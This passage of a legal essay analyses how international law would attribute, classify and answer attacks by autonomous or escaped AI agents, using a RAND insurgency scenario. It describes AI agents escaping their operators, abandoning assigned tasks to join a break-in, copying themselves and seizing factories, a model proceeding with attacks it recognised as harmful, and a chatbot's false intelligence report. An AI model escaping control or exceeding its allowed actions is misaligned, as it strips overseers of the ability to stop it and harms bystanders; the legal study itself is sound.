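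In *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, Antunes finds two kinds of autonomy in the ICJ's judgments. A group has operational autonomy if it has its own means to act, such as weapons and training, and functional autonomy if it is free to decide how to use them. The contras lacked operational autonomy because they relied on American supplies, but their acts were not attributable to the United States because they had functional autonomy.

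Antunes holds that AI has no functional autonomy, since it only repeats what its developers put into it. He still thinks victims could rarely hold a state responsible for the AI it uses, because the people who limit the AI's choices usually work for a private company. A victim would have to link the AI to its programmers and then the programmers to the state. States could exploit this by claiming that they never controlled the programming.

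This argument gives too little weight to the people who deploy the system. A state is responsible for a missile that its army fires at a hospital, even if a private company built the missile. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, makes the same point with the example of an automatic defence system that guards a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. The system fires without waiting for a human to confirm the target. The commander did wrong by using a weapon that could do this, and the state is responsible because the commander is one of its organs.

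Haataja defends the same conclusion for software. He compares Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges as its makers had planned, with Mayhem, which won a 2016 US contest for automated hacking systems and often surprised its developers. Mayhem chose its own tactics but still pursued the goal they had given it. Haataja argues that autonomy changes human control but does not end it. Even if a national law made such a program a legal person, that would not free the state of responsibility, because people would still have programmed it.

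Boutin holds that attribution always requires human conduct, but she looks for that conduct higher up the chain of command as machines become more autonomous. If an operator really controls a system, the relevant acts are the operator's. If the system fires by itself, or recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, the relevant acts may be those of the officials who chose to deploy it.

Boutin thinks the link between a person and a future AI that develops beyond human control might be too weak to establish responsibility. A court could then treat the AI itself as an agent of the state, but she is uneasy about this because it implies that a machine is something like a person. Gupta reports that Boutin absolves the state in such a case, but her position is more tentative than that.

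Pacholska is more willing to treat such a weapon as a state agent. She thinks it would be unfair to try a commander in a military court because a complex weapon malfunctioned, if it had been properly tested and was used in the conditions it was tested for. If the weapon counted as a state agent, victims could hold the state responsible without blaming the commander. She acknowledges that this would be new law. Gupta objects that the existing articles are about human beings and that nobody has given a legal basis for extending them to weapons.

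Analysts also disagree about the role of causation. Boutin looks for a causal link between a human decision and the breach, and Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, would hold states responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI they deploy. Gupta and Pacholska maintain that the Commission's articles attribute conduct according to who acted, not what the act caused. They seem right about attribution, but causation matters when a victim claims compensation, because Article 31 requires a state to repair the injury its wrongful act caused.

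### An AI that has escaped its operator

Treating the AI as a tool works well as long as it pursues its operator's goal, even by unexpected means. Suppose a military agency releases an AI agent to disable a radar network and then cannot recall it. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers because they offer a way into the radar network. The agency did not foresee the break-in, but the act is attributable to the state because it served the mission.

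The argument is weaker if the agent pursues something unrelated to its assigned task. Haataja assumes that a program can pursue only the overall goal people gave it. That was reasonable in 2021, but the OpenAI agents that abandoned their assigned tasks in 2026 do not fit this assumption. Antunes's assumption that an AI merely repeats its developers' intentions has the same problem. If such agents do have some functional autonomy, his distinction would make states even less responsible for them.

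The effect of an escape also depends on which article applies. If a state organ launched the agent, the launch remains an act of the state whatever the agent does next. If the state hired a company to launch it, Article 8 applies, and effective control requires that the state be able to stop the operation until it ends, which nobody can do once the AI has escaped. Haataja argues that it is enough for the state to have controlled the company when it programmed and deployed the agent. This would stop states from avoiding responsibility by hiring careless contractors, but it drops the requirement that control continue throughout the operation.

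The most defensible position seems to be that a state is responsible for releasing an AI it could not reliably stop, if the release breached an obligation, and must repair the harm that follows. It is harder to describe everything the AI does in later years as the state's own conduct. The distinction matters because a state that committed one reckless act owes compensation, while a state whose wrongful conduct continues must also end it, which in this case it could not do.

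The releasing state might plead force majeure, which excuses a state for breaching an obligation when events beyond its control made compliance impossible. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept this plea for a simple mechanical malfunction. But under Article 23, a state cannot use it if it brought about the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state that released an agent without a reliable way to recall it would probably have done one or the other.

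### Due diligence

If no state operated the AI, an injured country can still claim that a state breached its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. A state that makes a proper effort but fails to prevent the harm has not breached this duty.

The leading case began in 1946, when mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. Similarly, in the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had not used its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces.

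Gupta relies on this duty, and on the related duties to protect human rights and prevent cross-border harm, in cases where no human controls the AI system any longer. He admits that a state could say it did its best, or that nobody could have predicted the behaviour of a system whose reasoning is opaque. He thinks the state would at least have to show that it had regulated the technology. The rule on cross-border harm is also largely limited to harm with physical consequences, so it might cover a flood but not a bank failure.

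States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. The British and Israeli governments have doubted that it is, while several European governments accept it. Accusing a state of failing to exercise due diligence would therefore be more open to dispute than accusing a state whose army had launched the AI.

#### The developer's home state

The state where a developer is based can act before an AI system causes harm. Boutin argues that human rights law already requires states to regulate the private companies in their jurisdiction that build these systems, and she suggests doing so through testing, monitoring and certification. She warns that each government may claim that another is responsible for regulating a multinational company, but she does not accept this as an excuse.

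After an AI system escapes, the home state's main advantage is its power over the company. By analogy with Albania's duty to warn ships about mines in the Corfu Channel, the state would have to warn the countries at risk. It could also order the company to stop related systems, preserve its records and help the victims' investigators.

A government would most clearly fail in its duty if it received a credible report of an escape, had the power to act, and did nothing. It would probably have met its duty if it had required careful testing and a company hid a leak from it. A government that had never made any rules is a harder case, but since the incidents of 2026 it could no longer convincingly claim that nobody foresaw an escape.

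#### The state that hosts the machines

A hosting state often knows nothing about the agents on its territory. The Corfu Channel rule forbids a state to "knowingly" allow harmful use of its territory, so the state does not have to search every data centre. If another government sends it reliable evidence, such as the addresses of the machines, it should investigate and, if it confirms the evidence, have the machines disconnected or take some other reasonable step.

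What is reasonable depends on the state's means. A country with a handful of cyber investigators might meet its duty by asking a hosting company to cut off the affected machines. A capable government breaches the duty if it refuses to look at good evidence or deliberately protects the machines. It is then responsible for its own failure, not for the attack itself, unless its protection amounts to adopting the attack under Article 11.

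### Companies and individuals

Companies and individuals answer mainly to national courts. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, applies the statute to AI agents. A person who orders an agent to break into a system is in much the same position as one who uses ordinary hacking software. If the instructions were vague, the case may depend on whether the person could have foreseen the break-in.

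The hardest case for prosecutors to prove would be one in which the agent did something that neither its developer nor its operator had expected. They might still succeed if the company had deliberately avoided finding out what the agent might do, which American courts call wilful blindness. Evidence of ignored warnings and disabled safeguards, as in OpenAI's case, would help them, but failing to understand a warning is not wilful blindness. When the advisory appeared in July 2026, no court had considered whether hacking by an autonomous agent could lead to criminal liability under the statute.

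Victims may do better in civil court. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent kept entering customers' accounts, with their consent, after Amazon had forbidden it. A judge found that Amazon was likely to win on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, although the order was on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird also describe a new California law that generally prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

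War crimes law is harder to apply to an escaped AI. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and in most cases prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. A commander who deliberately uses an AI to kill civilians can be guilty, but an engineer whose test agent escapes and unexpectedly kills people almost certainly cannot be. A war crime also requires an armed conflict. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a machine's act would not be such a crime because a machine cannot form the required intent.

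State responsibility usually does not require a guilty mind, so a state may have to pay compensation for an attack even if no individual can be punished for it. *Humanity in War* warns that courts may also blame the wrong person, such as a user who had little influence over what an autonomous weapon did.

### Five candidates in the Robot Insurgency scenario

Someone may still be responsible for the agents in RAND's scenario, even though nobody controls them. The players' legal advisers would have to find out how the agents got loose, and each of five possible findings would lead to a different claim.

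A foreign military might have launched the agents. If, for instance, it had sent an agent to sabotage American water systems and then lost control of it, the launch and the sabotage would be acts of that state under Article 4, even if the damage far exceeded what the state intended. If someone else had tampered with the agent, Marques would still hold the launching state responsible for the foreseeable results, because methods of manipulating AI systems are well known. The agents' later seizure of factories is less clearly that state's conduct, but the United States could claim compensation for it as a result of the launch.

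The United States would need good evidence before it accused China or anyone else of this. No comprehensive rules set out how strong the evidence must be. The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' team think an accusing state generally bears the burden of proof even outside court. The European members accept that the state should support its accusation, but think a formal burden should apply only before a court or tribunal.

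The agents might instead have come from a private developer. The developer's home state would be responsible only if the state had failed to exercise due diligence, for example by ignoring reports that the agents had escaped. If the developer was American, that state would be the United States. Other countries under attack might then demand compensation from Washington, or at least the company's records, while Americans were still looking for a foreign attacker.

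There would be many hosting states, probably including the United States. If compromised machines in China were attacking American power stations, China would not be responsible for failing to stop them until it knew, or must have known, about them. If Washington sent China the machines' addresses and China refused to act, the United States could hold it responsible for the refusal, but could not treat every attack from those machines as a Chinese attack.

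The families of the dead in Los Angeles and the businesses that lost money could sue the company that built or ran the agents. In California, the company could not defend itself merely by arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. Criminal charges would probably depend on what its staff knew before the escape.

There may also be no one legally responsible. Unknown people might have modified a freely downloadable model, or the agents might have escaped from a test despite reasonable precautions by the company and its government. Investigators might also fail to trace the agents. The victims would then have no state to claim from, unless one chose to adopt the attack as its own.

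States could close part of this gap by agreeing to strict liability, under which the responsible party pays even if it took every precaution. They did this for space objects in 1972. A Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Canada did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Boutin thinks states should discuss such a rule for military AI. Strict liability would not help with an agent of unknown origin unless the treaty also specified who must pay.

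## Deciding whether the law sees an armed conflict, and which kind

Even if a government under attack has nobody to claim compensation from, it has to know whether its soldiers are in an armed conflict, because that determines whom they may kill. Whatever the government announces, lawyers compare the facts with the definition that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave in 1995, when Duško Tadić challenged its power to try him.

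Lawyers have drawn two tests from the definition's wording. Between states, any "resort to armed force" is enough. In a conflict with a non-state group, where the definition requires "protracted armed violence", the violence must reach a certain intensity and the group must be organised. Radin and Coats (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*, note that most states accepted a similar formula in the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

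### Force between states

Common Article 2, which appears in all four 1949 Geneva Conventions, determines when the rules for wars between states apply. It covers declared wars and any other armed conflict between states that have joined the conventions, even if one of them denies that there is a state of war.

Radin and Coats follow the ICRC's view that any armed force between states creates an armed conflict, whatever its reasons or intensity. This low threshold protects people from the start of a clash, when a captured pilot already needs the rights of a prisoner of war. A minority of lawyers would require a minimum level of fighting. A committee of the International Law Association took that position in 2010, partly because states often treat small clashes as mere incidents.

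An AI adversary's attack can start an international armed conflict only if the law attributes it to a state, under the control tests or the other rules of attribution. The attack must also amount to armed force. Lawyers generally accept that a cyber operation meets this requirement if it kills people or wrecks equipment as a bomb would, but they disagree about one that only shuts computers down.

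#### Accidents and unauthorised attacks

The conventions have no rule about force that a state uses by accident or that its soldiers use without permission. The ICRC rejects the argument that such force can create an armed conflict like any other because the test is factual and reasons do not matter. Its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention excludes mistakes and individuals' unauthorised acts that the state does not endorse, although the state may still be responsible for the harm.

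State practice mostly supports the ICRC's view. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. China did not believe this, but neither government treated the bombing as the start of a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan without hurting anybody. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and India later dismissed three air force officers, but neither country claimed that an armed conflict had begun.

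An army's autonomous drone might similarly cross a border and kill foreign soldiers without being ordered to. If the army grounds its other drones and its government apologises, the ICRC would not consider this an armed conflict. If the army keeps flying them after the first deaths, or moves troops into the area they cleared, its government begins to look as if it has endorsed the attack. The state would be responsible for the attack in both cases, so it can owe compensation without being at war with the victim.

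An escaped agent is harder to classify because its government cannot prove its good faith by stopping the attacks. The government can still disown the attacks, warn the countries at risk and hand over its records. If it did all this promptly, the victim would have a weak case that the two states are fighting each other.

#### The Chinese ship

AI could also help to start a war between states without attacking anybody. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing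 to board the ship and military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war". CNN itself wrote, more cautiously, that an American operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked escalating into an armed conflict. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

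The caution is justified because the planned operation was a boarding, not a strike. CNN did not report what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, and the legal answer depends partly on both. A state at war may stop neutral merchant ships and search them for military goods bound for its enemy, and doing so does not start a war with the neutral state. A Chinese warship, however, would have been immune from search. If American forces had fought their way onto one, or exchanged fire with a Chinese escort, they would almost certainly have crossed the threshold of armed conflict.

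The ICRC's exception for mistakes probably would not have applied. The United States said that in Belgrade it had not known it was attacking China. Here it knew whose ship it was and intended to use force if necessary, and was mistaken only in its reason for acting. The parties to the resulting war would have been the United States and China. The chatbot would not have been a party, just as a human informant who lied would not have been.

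### Violence between a state and an armed group

If no state is behind an attack, the only kind of armed conflict the law could recognize is a non-international one. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions requires each party to such a conflict to treat humanely anyone not taking part in the fighting, including enemies who have surrendered, and to care for the wounded. It forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and punishment without a proper trial.

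The article does not define the conflicts it covers. Radin and Coats explain that many governments liked this vagueness in 1949 because they did not want to give rebels legitimacy or let outsiders regulate how they kept order at home. Some governments have since found it useful to admit that a conflict exists, because the law of armed conflict gives their forces more freedom than human rights law does.

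A later treaty, Additional Protocol II of 1977, covers a narrower class of conflicts, in which the rebels control territory and have a responsible command. The United States has not ratified it, so the lower threshold in Common Article 3 applies to an attack on American soil.

#### Intensity

The intensity test separates armed conflicts from riots, banditry and other violence that police can handle. In 2008 the Yugoslavia tribunal listed the indicators of intensity from its earlier cases in its judgment on Ljube Boškoski, a former interior minister of Macedonia, and Johan Tarčulovski, a police officer. The case arose from fighting in 2001 between the Macedonian government and ethnic Albanian rebels. The judges considered how serious the attacks were, how widely they spread, how long they lasted, how many people died or fled, and how much the fighting destroyed. They also considered the weapons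 used, any sieges or front lines, and whether the government had sent in its armed forces.

None of these indicators is essential. Judges also count the violence of both sides together, so a government's own response can help a crisis meet the threshold.

Lawyers disagree about whether a short burst of severe violence can count as an armed conflict. In 1989 about 40 armed people attacked an army barracks at La Tablada in Argentina and fought for some 30 hours. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that this was an armed conflict, mainly because it was a planned military operation against a military target. Most other cases have involved campaigns that lasted months.

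An AI adversary could do enough damage to pass this test, but analysts would learn little about it from front lines and troop numbers. Radin and Coats also point out that machines fighting for an armed group might destroy a great deal of property but kill few people. If judges give more weight to human life than to property, such fighting may never count as intense. If they weigh the two equally, a battle between cheap drones could trigger rules that let soldiers kill people for belonging to the group. Radin and Coats do not choose between these results, but the first seems preferable because this branch of law exists to limit human suffering.

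#### Organisation

Radin and Coats give three reasons for requiring a group to be organised. The requirement excludes individuals who act alone. In the past, only a coordinated group could produce violence on the necessary scale, though technology has weakened that link. Their most important reason is that a group needs some structure to obey the law of armed conflict.

The *Boškoski* judgment groups the indicators of organisation under five headings: command, the ability to carry out coordinated operations, logistics, discipline together with the ability to apply the law, and the ability to speak with one voice. These indicators come from cases about human rebels, but a lawyer could look for each of them in a group of AI agents.

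Evidence of command includes a headquarters, a general staff, internal regulations and orders that fighters obey. Developers already build systems in which a lead agent divides a task among other agents and collects their results. This resembles a chain of command, but the judges also required leaders to be able to exert authority over members. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026, some joined the break-in when others called for it and some refused. The agents could influence one another, but none was in charge. An investigator would look for a case in which an agent changed course because the lead agent told it to.

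Agents that share messages, divide up targets and wait for one another are clearly coordinating. But copies of one model that had never been in contact might attack power stations in several countries on the same day because they had the same training and saw the same opportunity. Analysts could easily mistake these separate attacks for a joint operation.

The US government faced a similar problem when it had to decide which groups were fighting alongside al-Qaida. *Armed Groups, Rebel Coalitions, and Transnational Groups* (Rodenhäuser 2017) cites the government's position that a group does not become an "associated force" merely by embracing al-Qaida's ideology. By the same reasoning, running on the same model does not by itself make agents one party. This also affects the assessment of intensity, because a lawyer can add together attacks in different places only if the same party carried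 them out.

For a human group, logistics means finding recruits, weapons, food and money. Radin and Coats observe that autonomous weapons do not need food, barracks or pay, and the same is true of AI agents. Agents do need computers, electricity and passwords, and they can add to their numbers by copying themselves. If they could keep getting these supplies for weeks while defenders were cutting off their machines, a lawyer could reasonably count this as logistics.

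Discipline is the hardest indicator to apply to AI systems. Armed groups train their members in rules and punish those who break them. A lead agent might shut down or replace a disobedient one, which would work partly like punishment. But this would be weak evidence of discipline unless the lead agent did it to enforce rules that protect people.

The law requires only that a group be able to obey the laws of war, and many groups that commit atrocities qualify. An AI that can recite the Geneva Conventions may still be unable to obey them. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it could recognise as harmful. For a group of such agents, a lawyer would have to show that something in the group could restrain its members.

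A group speaks with one voice if it can negotiate and keep an agreement. Most AI agents can produce a fluent ceasefire offer, so an offer alone would be almost worthless as evidence of organisation. The other side would need to know whether an agent's promise committed the other copies, including those that had lost contact or that somebody had modified. A local truce that agents across a network observed would be good evidence of organisation.

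A swarm with a working lead agent might therefore do as well as many human rebels on command, coordination and logistics, but a crowd of identical agents acting separately would fail on those measures too. Since the indicators are not requirements, a swarm could in principle qualify without a spokesman. Being unable to restrain its members is a more serious failing, because Radin and Coats infer from the treaties that every party must have a system of control that makes obedience possible.

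### Small groups, scattered groups and groups without people

Radin and Coats were writing about human groups that use autonomous weapons. They argue that such a group could manage with fewer officers and simpler supply lines and still count as an organised armed group. A simpler structure might even help its leaders ensure that it obeys the law.

Radin and Coats then imagine that machines have replaced nearly everybody, leaving a group of five people who can inflict violence on the scale of a war. One could argue that the law of armed conflict should apply, because the violence is more than the police can handle and five people can obey the law as well as 5,000. But a party to a conflict is supposed to be a collective, and the drafters of the treaties probably did not have five people in mind. If five were enough, the organisation test would exclude hardly any groups. Governments might also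 hesitate to give such a small group the standing of a party. Radin and Coats leave the question unresolved.

An AI adversary takes this further, to a group with no people. The scale of the violence is still a reason to apply the law, but the other argument for including the five no longer works because there is nobody the law could address.

Radin and Coats also consider a group that loses control of its weapons. If commanders throughout the group could not adjust their weapons as conditions changed, the group might no longer have the structure to obey the law of armed conflict. A terrorist organisation that released a swarm it could not direct might therefore fail the organisation test. The government could then prosecute its members, but could not rely on the law of armed conflict to kill them as enemy fighters.

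Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, reduces the long lists of indicators to three criteria. A party must be a collective entity, be capable of sufficiently intense violence, and have internal structures sufficient to ensure respect for basic humanitarian norms. A large swarm could meet the violence criterion and, if its members really worked together, perhaps the collective one. It would most likely fail the criterion on humanitarian norms. His criteria therefore give much the same result as the minimum that Radin and Coats propose, although he notes that some judgments and UN reports have concentrated on a group's ability to fight.

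Two other ICRC advisers, Vité and Gallino (2024), have made the argument most useful to anyone who wants to classify a swarm as a party. In *Decentralized armed groups*, they argue that a group of small, loosely cooperating cells can qualify without a strict hierarchy if its leaders have "operational command", meaning that they can assign missions, deploy units and move forces around. The cells can choose their own targets and methods. In one of its Kosovo cases, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that the Kosovo Liberation Army was organised at a time when it had no working disciplinary system and a charismatic leader was coordinating village defence units that had formed spontaneously.

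Many multi-agent systems have more structure than those villages did, but the villagers lived under one authority and knew whom they were following. Vité and Gallino still require leaders to have authority over the cells, so it is not enough for cells to fight the same enemy.

They also argue that a lawyer can sometimes infer organisation from intensity, because people who fight long battles with heavy weapons must have planned, trained and found supplies, even if outsiders cannot see how. They cite the scholar Arai-Takahashi, who distinguishes this inference from the bolder claim that very intense violence might lower the amount of organisation the law requires.

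The inference is sound for people but unreliable for software. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world by itself and did billions of dollars of damage. The copies of the program were not organised, although the Russian officers whom American prosecutors later charged were. A destructive swarm might be equally disorganised, so an investigator would need separate evidence that its agents were following a common plan. Arai-Takahashi's bolder idea would make almost any sufficiently destructive program a party to a war.

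### Can a party consist entirely of software?

All of these tests assume that the group has human members. Lewis (2022) writes in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* that present international law "essentially presupposes humans" as its legal agents. States and international organisations also have duties, but they carry them out through the people who make them up. Lewis is discussing how parties to a conflict use AI rather than AI adversaries, but the conclusion would rule out a party made up only of software.

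The opposing view is that a group's legal status should depend on what it does. None of the *Boškoski* indicators requires members to be human, and Rodenhäuser's criteria describe abilities. The legal definition of an enemy has also changed over time. Rodenhäuser quotes the jurist Alberico Gentili, who wrote in the sixteenth century that a true enemy had "a state, a senate, a treasury, united and harmonious citizens". Rebels without these could not be parties to a war in Gentili's sense, but many can be today. Some modern scholars, whom Rodenhäuser also cites, think that organisation hardly matters if a group resists so strongly that the government has to use military means. On that approach, a swarm that could hold off an army would be a party to the conflict, whether or not its members were human.

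Lewis has the better account of the law as it stands. The indicators don't include being human because every group before the judges was human. More importantly, a party to a conflict has duties, and lawyers have had to explain why Common Article 3 binds rebels who never signed it. One common explanation is that a state accepts a treaty on behalf of everybody in its territory, and another is that international law places some duties directly on individuals. Neither easily extends to a program. No court could try it, and the people who wrote it may have had nothing to do with the attack.

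States could agree to treat an AI as a party, as they once did with rebels, but the benefit to them is hard to see. They accepted that rebels could have duties partly because they hoped rebels would spare prisoners in return for the same treatment. An AI might care about such a bargain, but nobody yet has evidence that one does.

### Could an AI be a civilian?

If an AI cannot be a party, one might ask whether it could be a civilian. Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, question whether only humans should count as civilians. They discuss intelligent robots that can decide and act without supervision, but not AI that exists only as software. Their example is a robot medic that shoots back at an attacker to protect its patient. If a human civilian did this, lawyers would ask whether the person was taking a direct part in hostilities and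 had therefore lost protection from attack.

Grimal and Pollard think the ICRC's guidance on direct participation deals badly with such robots and could leave a civilian object better protected than a human combatant. They reject the guidance's presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, and prefer to judge each case on its facts. They would also add a "Turing-like test", based on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if its conversation passes for a person's.

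Existing law can solve more of this problem than they suggest. The 1977 protocol on international conflicts defines a civilian as a person, so a robot is an object. Soldiers can apply the same test to it as to a data centre, without deciding whether it is participating in hostilities. A robot medic is a special case, but human medical staff may use weapons to defend their patients without losing protection, and lawyers could apply the same rule to the robot. Doubtful cases would remain, since soldiers must also give the benefit of the doubt to objects that normally have a civilian use.

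Under the law, every person who does not belong to the armed forces or an organised armed group is a civilian. Vité and Gallino accept that fighters in cells too disorganised to form a group may therefore be civilians. Soldiers can attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. If an AI counted as a person, a swarm that failed the organisation test would have the same protection between its attacks. That result would be perverse, no government is likely to accept it, and the treaties do not require it.

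### The two tests in the Robot Insurgency scenario

In the first turn of RAND's exercise, nobody in Washington knows who the attacker is. If a state deliberately caused the deaths in Los Angeles, an international armed conflict nevertheless began with the attack. The president's lawyers would have to give advice before they could classify the situation. Until they knew more, the cautious course would be to follow whichever rule gave people more protection. For example, soldiers would use lethal force only under the rules that apply to police, but would treat any captured foreign soldier as a prisoner of war.

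The discovery in the second turn that nobody controls the agents does not quite rule out a conflict between states. If a foreign military had launched an agent against the United States and then lost control of it, any sabotage that killed people or destroyed equipment would have been armed force between states. If the two governments then stopped fighting, later attacks by the agents would not by themselves keep that conflict going. If the agent had escaped from a foreign military laboratory by accident, and the government disowned the attacks, the ICRC's exception would probably mean that no such conflict had begun. There would also be no conflict between states if the agents came from a private company or an unknown source.

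The United States could still start an international armed conflict by its response. If it bombed a data centre in China without China's consent to destroy agents there, the ICRC would classify this use of force on Chinese territory as an armed conflict between the two states, whatever the bombs were meant to hit. Some lawyers would make an exception where a state aims only at a non-state group and leaves the host state's forces and property alone. That exception would be hard to apply here because a data centre would usually belong to somebody in the host country. Whether the United States had a right to bomb it in self-defence is a separate question.

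The case for a non-international armed conflict is strongest on intensity. The attacks hit systems across the country and continue into a second week, and the agents are taking over factories. A single day with 26 deaths would probably not be enough on its own. If the president sent in the armed forces, and especially if they used the electromagnetic pulse weapons that some players proposed, a lawyer could plausibly argue that the violence had gone beyond what law enforcement could handle.

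The organisation test is much harder to meet. Attacks around the world suggest coordination, and the seized factories might become a source of supplies, but the players have no evidence of a command structure or of any means of making the agents follow rules. The agents do not communicate with anybody, so they cannot negotiate. Even if investigators found a lead agent giving orders, Lewis's objection would remain. On the best reading of present law, the scenario is not a non-international armed conflict, however much destruction the agents cause.

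That would change if people joined the fighting. An armed militia that defended the agents' data centres against the army could become a party to the conflict if it was organised and the fighting was intense enough. Its members would then be lawful targets, but an employee who kept the computers running without knowing what was on them would not.

### The law that applies without an armed conflict

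When neither test is met, national law and human rights law govern the response. Vité and Gallino find this unsatisfactory for intense fighting with a decentralised human group, because the government must follow rules meant for police work while no clear legal framework covers the group's military activities. They would rather apply the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides and has detailed rules on humanitarian aid and health care.

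Their argument is much weaker when the attacker is an AI. There is no good reason to expect the agents to obey Common Article 3 because a lawyer has classified them as a party. The government also does not need the law of armed conflict to destroy machines, since machines have no right to life. It still needs legal authority, as police do when they seize a computer, and it may owe the owner compensation.

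Peacetime law restricts the government much more when using force would endanger bystanders, and the standard is then far stricter than the wartime rule against excessive civilian harm. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a crowded building. The court held that the state could not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. It had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that carried nobody or only the attackers, but it found that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons even in those cases.

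The German court's distinction fits the self-driving vehicles in RAND's scenario well. If agents were steering an empty lorry towards a crowd, the police could destroy it. But if the agents had taken over a taxi with a passenger inside, the court's reasoning would forbid officers to kill the passenger deliberately, even to save more people.

Other courts have allowed governments slightly more discretion. In 2002, Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege by armed hostage-takers, and more than a hundred hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas because the danger was extreme and the gas left the hostages a high chance of survival. It still found that Russia had violated their right to life by planning the rescue badly. A government that cut off a city's power to stop a swarm would likewise have to show that it had prepared for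 patients on ventilators.

Calling the crisis an armed conflict would relax these limits without restraining the agents. Rodenhäuser quotes a warning by the lawyer Charles Garraway about proposals to drop the organisation requirement for human groups. Garraway thought their effect was less to protect people than "to widen the authority for armed forces to use lethal force". The warning applies more strongly to an AI adversary, which has no human fighters, so everyone the wider authority put at risk of being killed would be a bystander.

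Even without that authority, national emergency laws may let the government deploy soldiers, impose curfews and take control of private data centres. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, permits a state to suspend some rights, such as freedom of movement, but never the right to life.

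## Deciding whether a state may use force in reply

A government's emergency powers end at its border, so it needs a justification under international law before it can bomb computers abroad that are running hostile agents. An armed conflict is not in itself a justification, because lawyers treat the right to resort to force separately from the rules for fighting. For example, two border patrols that exchange fire may start an international armed conflict even though neither state has suffered anything grave enough to justify an invasion. A state that has the right to defend itself can also break the law of armed conflict in how it fights.

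The rules on resort to force restrict a government's reply only when it extends into another country. A government therefore does not need a right of self-defence to destroy infected servers or hijacked robots on its own territory.

### When an attack is grave enough

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists three exceptions. A state may use force on another state's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but the Charter does not define "armed attack".

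In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a mere frontier incident. Only an armed attack gives a state the right to reply with force, so a state can suffer unlawful force without gaining that right. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. The court's threshold is not very high, however, since in 2003 it did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack.

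Lawyers apply the same test to cyberattacks by looking at their effects on people and objects. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (internationallaw.blog, 2026) predicts that AI will reinforce this focus on effects, because it is difficult and sometimes impossible to determine what anyone intended when an opaque system acts.

States disagree about which effects count as force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) explains that deaths and physical damage clearly do. A growing number of governments also include attacks that delete data or stop computers from working. A few go further, including Norway, which thinks sabotaging a country's banking system might count. Buchan rejects this last position because he reads Article 2(4) as a ban on violence.

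The attack in RAND's scenario probably qualifies as an armed attack. If a foreign air force had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and damaged water and power systems, hardly anyone would call it a mere frontier incident, and a cyberattack with the same results should be classified the same way. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, but the deaths are the main reason this attack would qualify. The argument would be much harder to make if the agents had only switched off pumps and substations that engineers could restart within hours.

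### An attack that no human decided on

Katie Johnston, a contributor to International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), argues that AI does not change the threshold of an armed attack, even if the AI is fully autonomous. She regards AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of giving humans reasons for their decisions. How or why a state reached its decision is irrelevant under the law on resort to force, and in her view the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention. A missile strike that a machine ordered by mistake is as grave as one that a general ordered deliberately. Johnston expects the rules of attribution to settle many of the new problems, and would not change the definition of an armed attack in anticipation.

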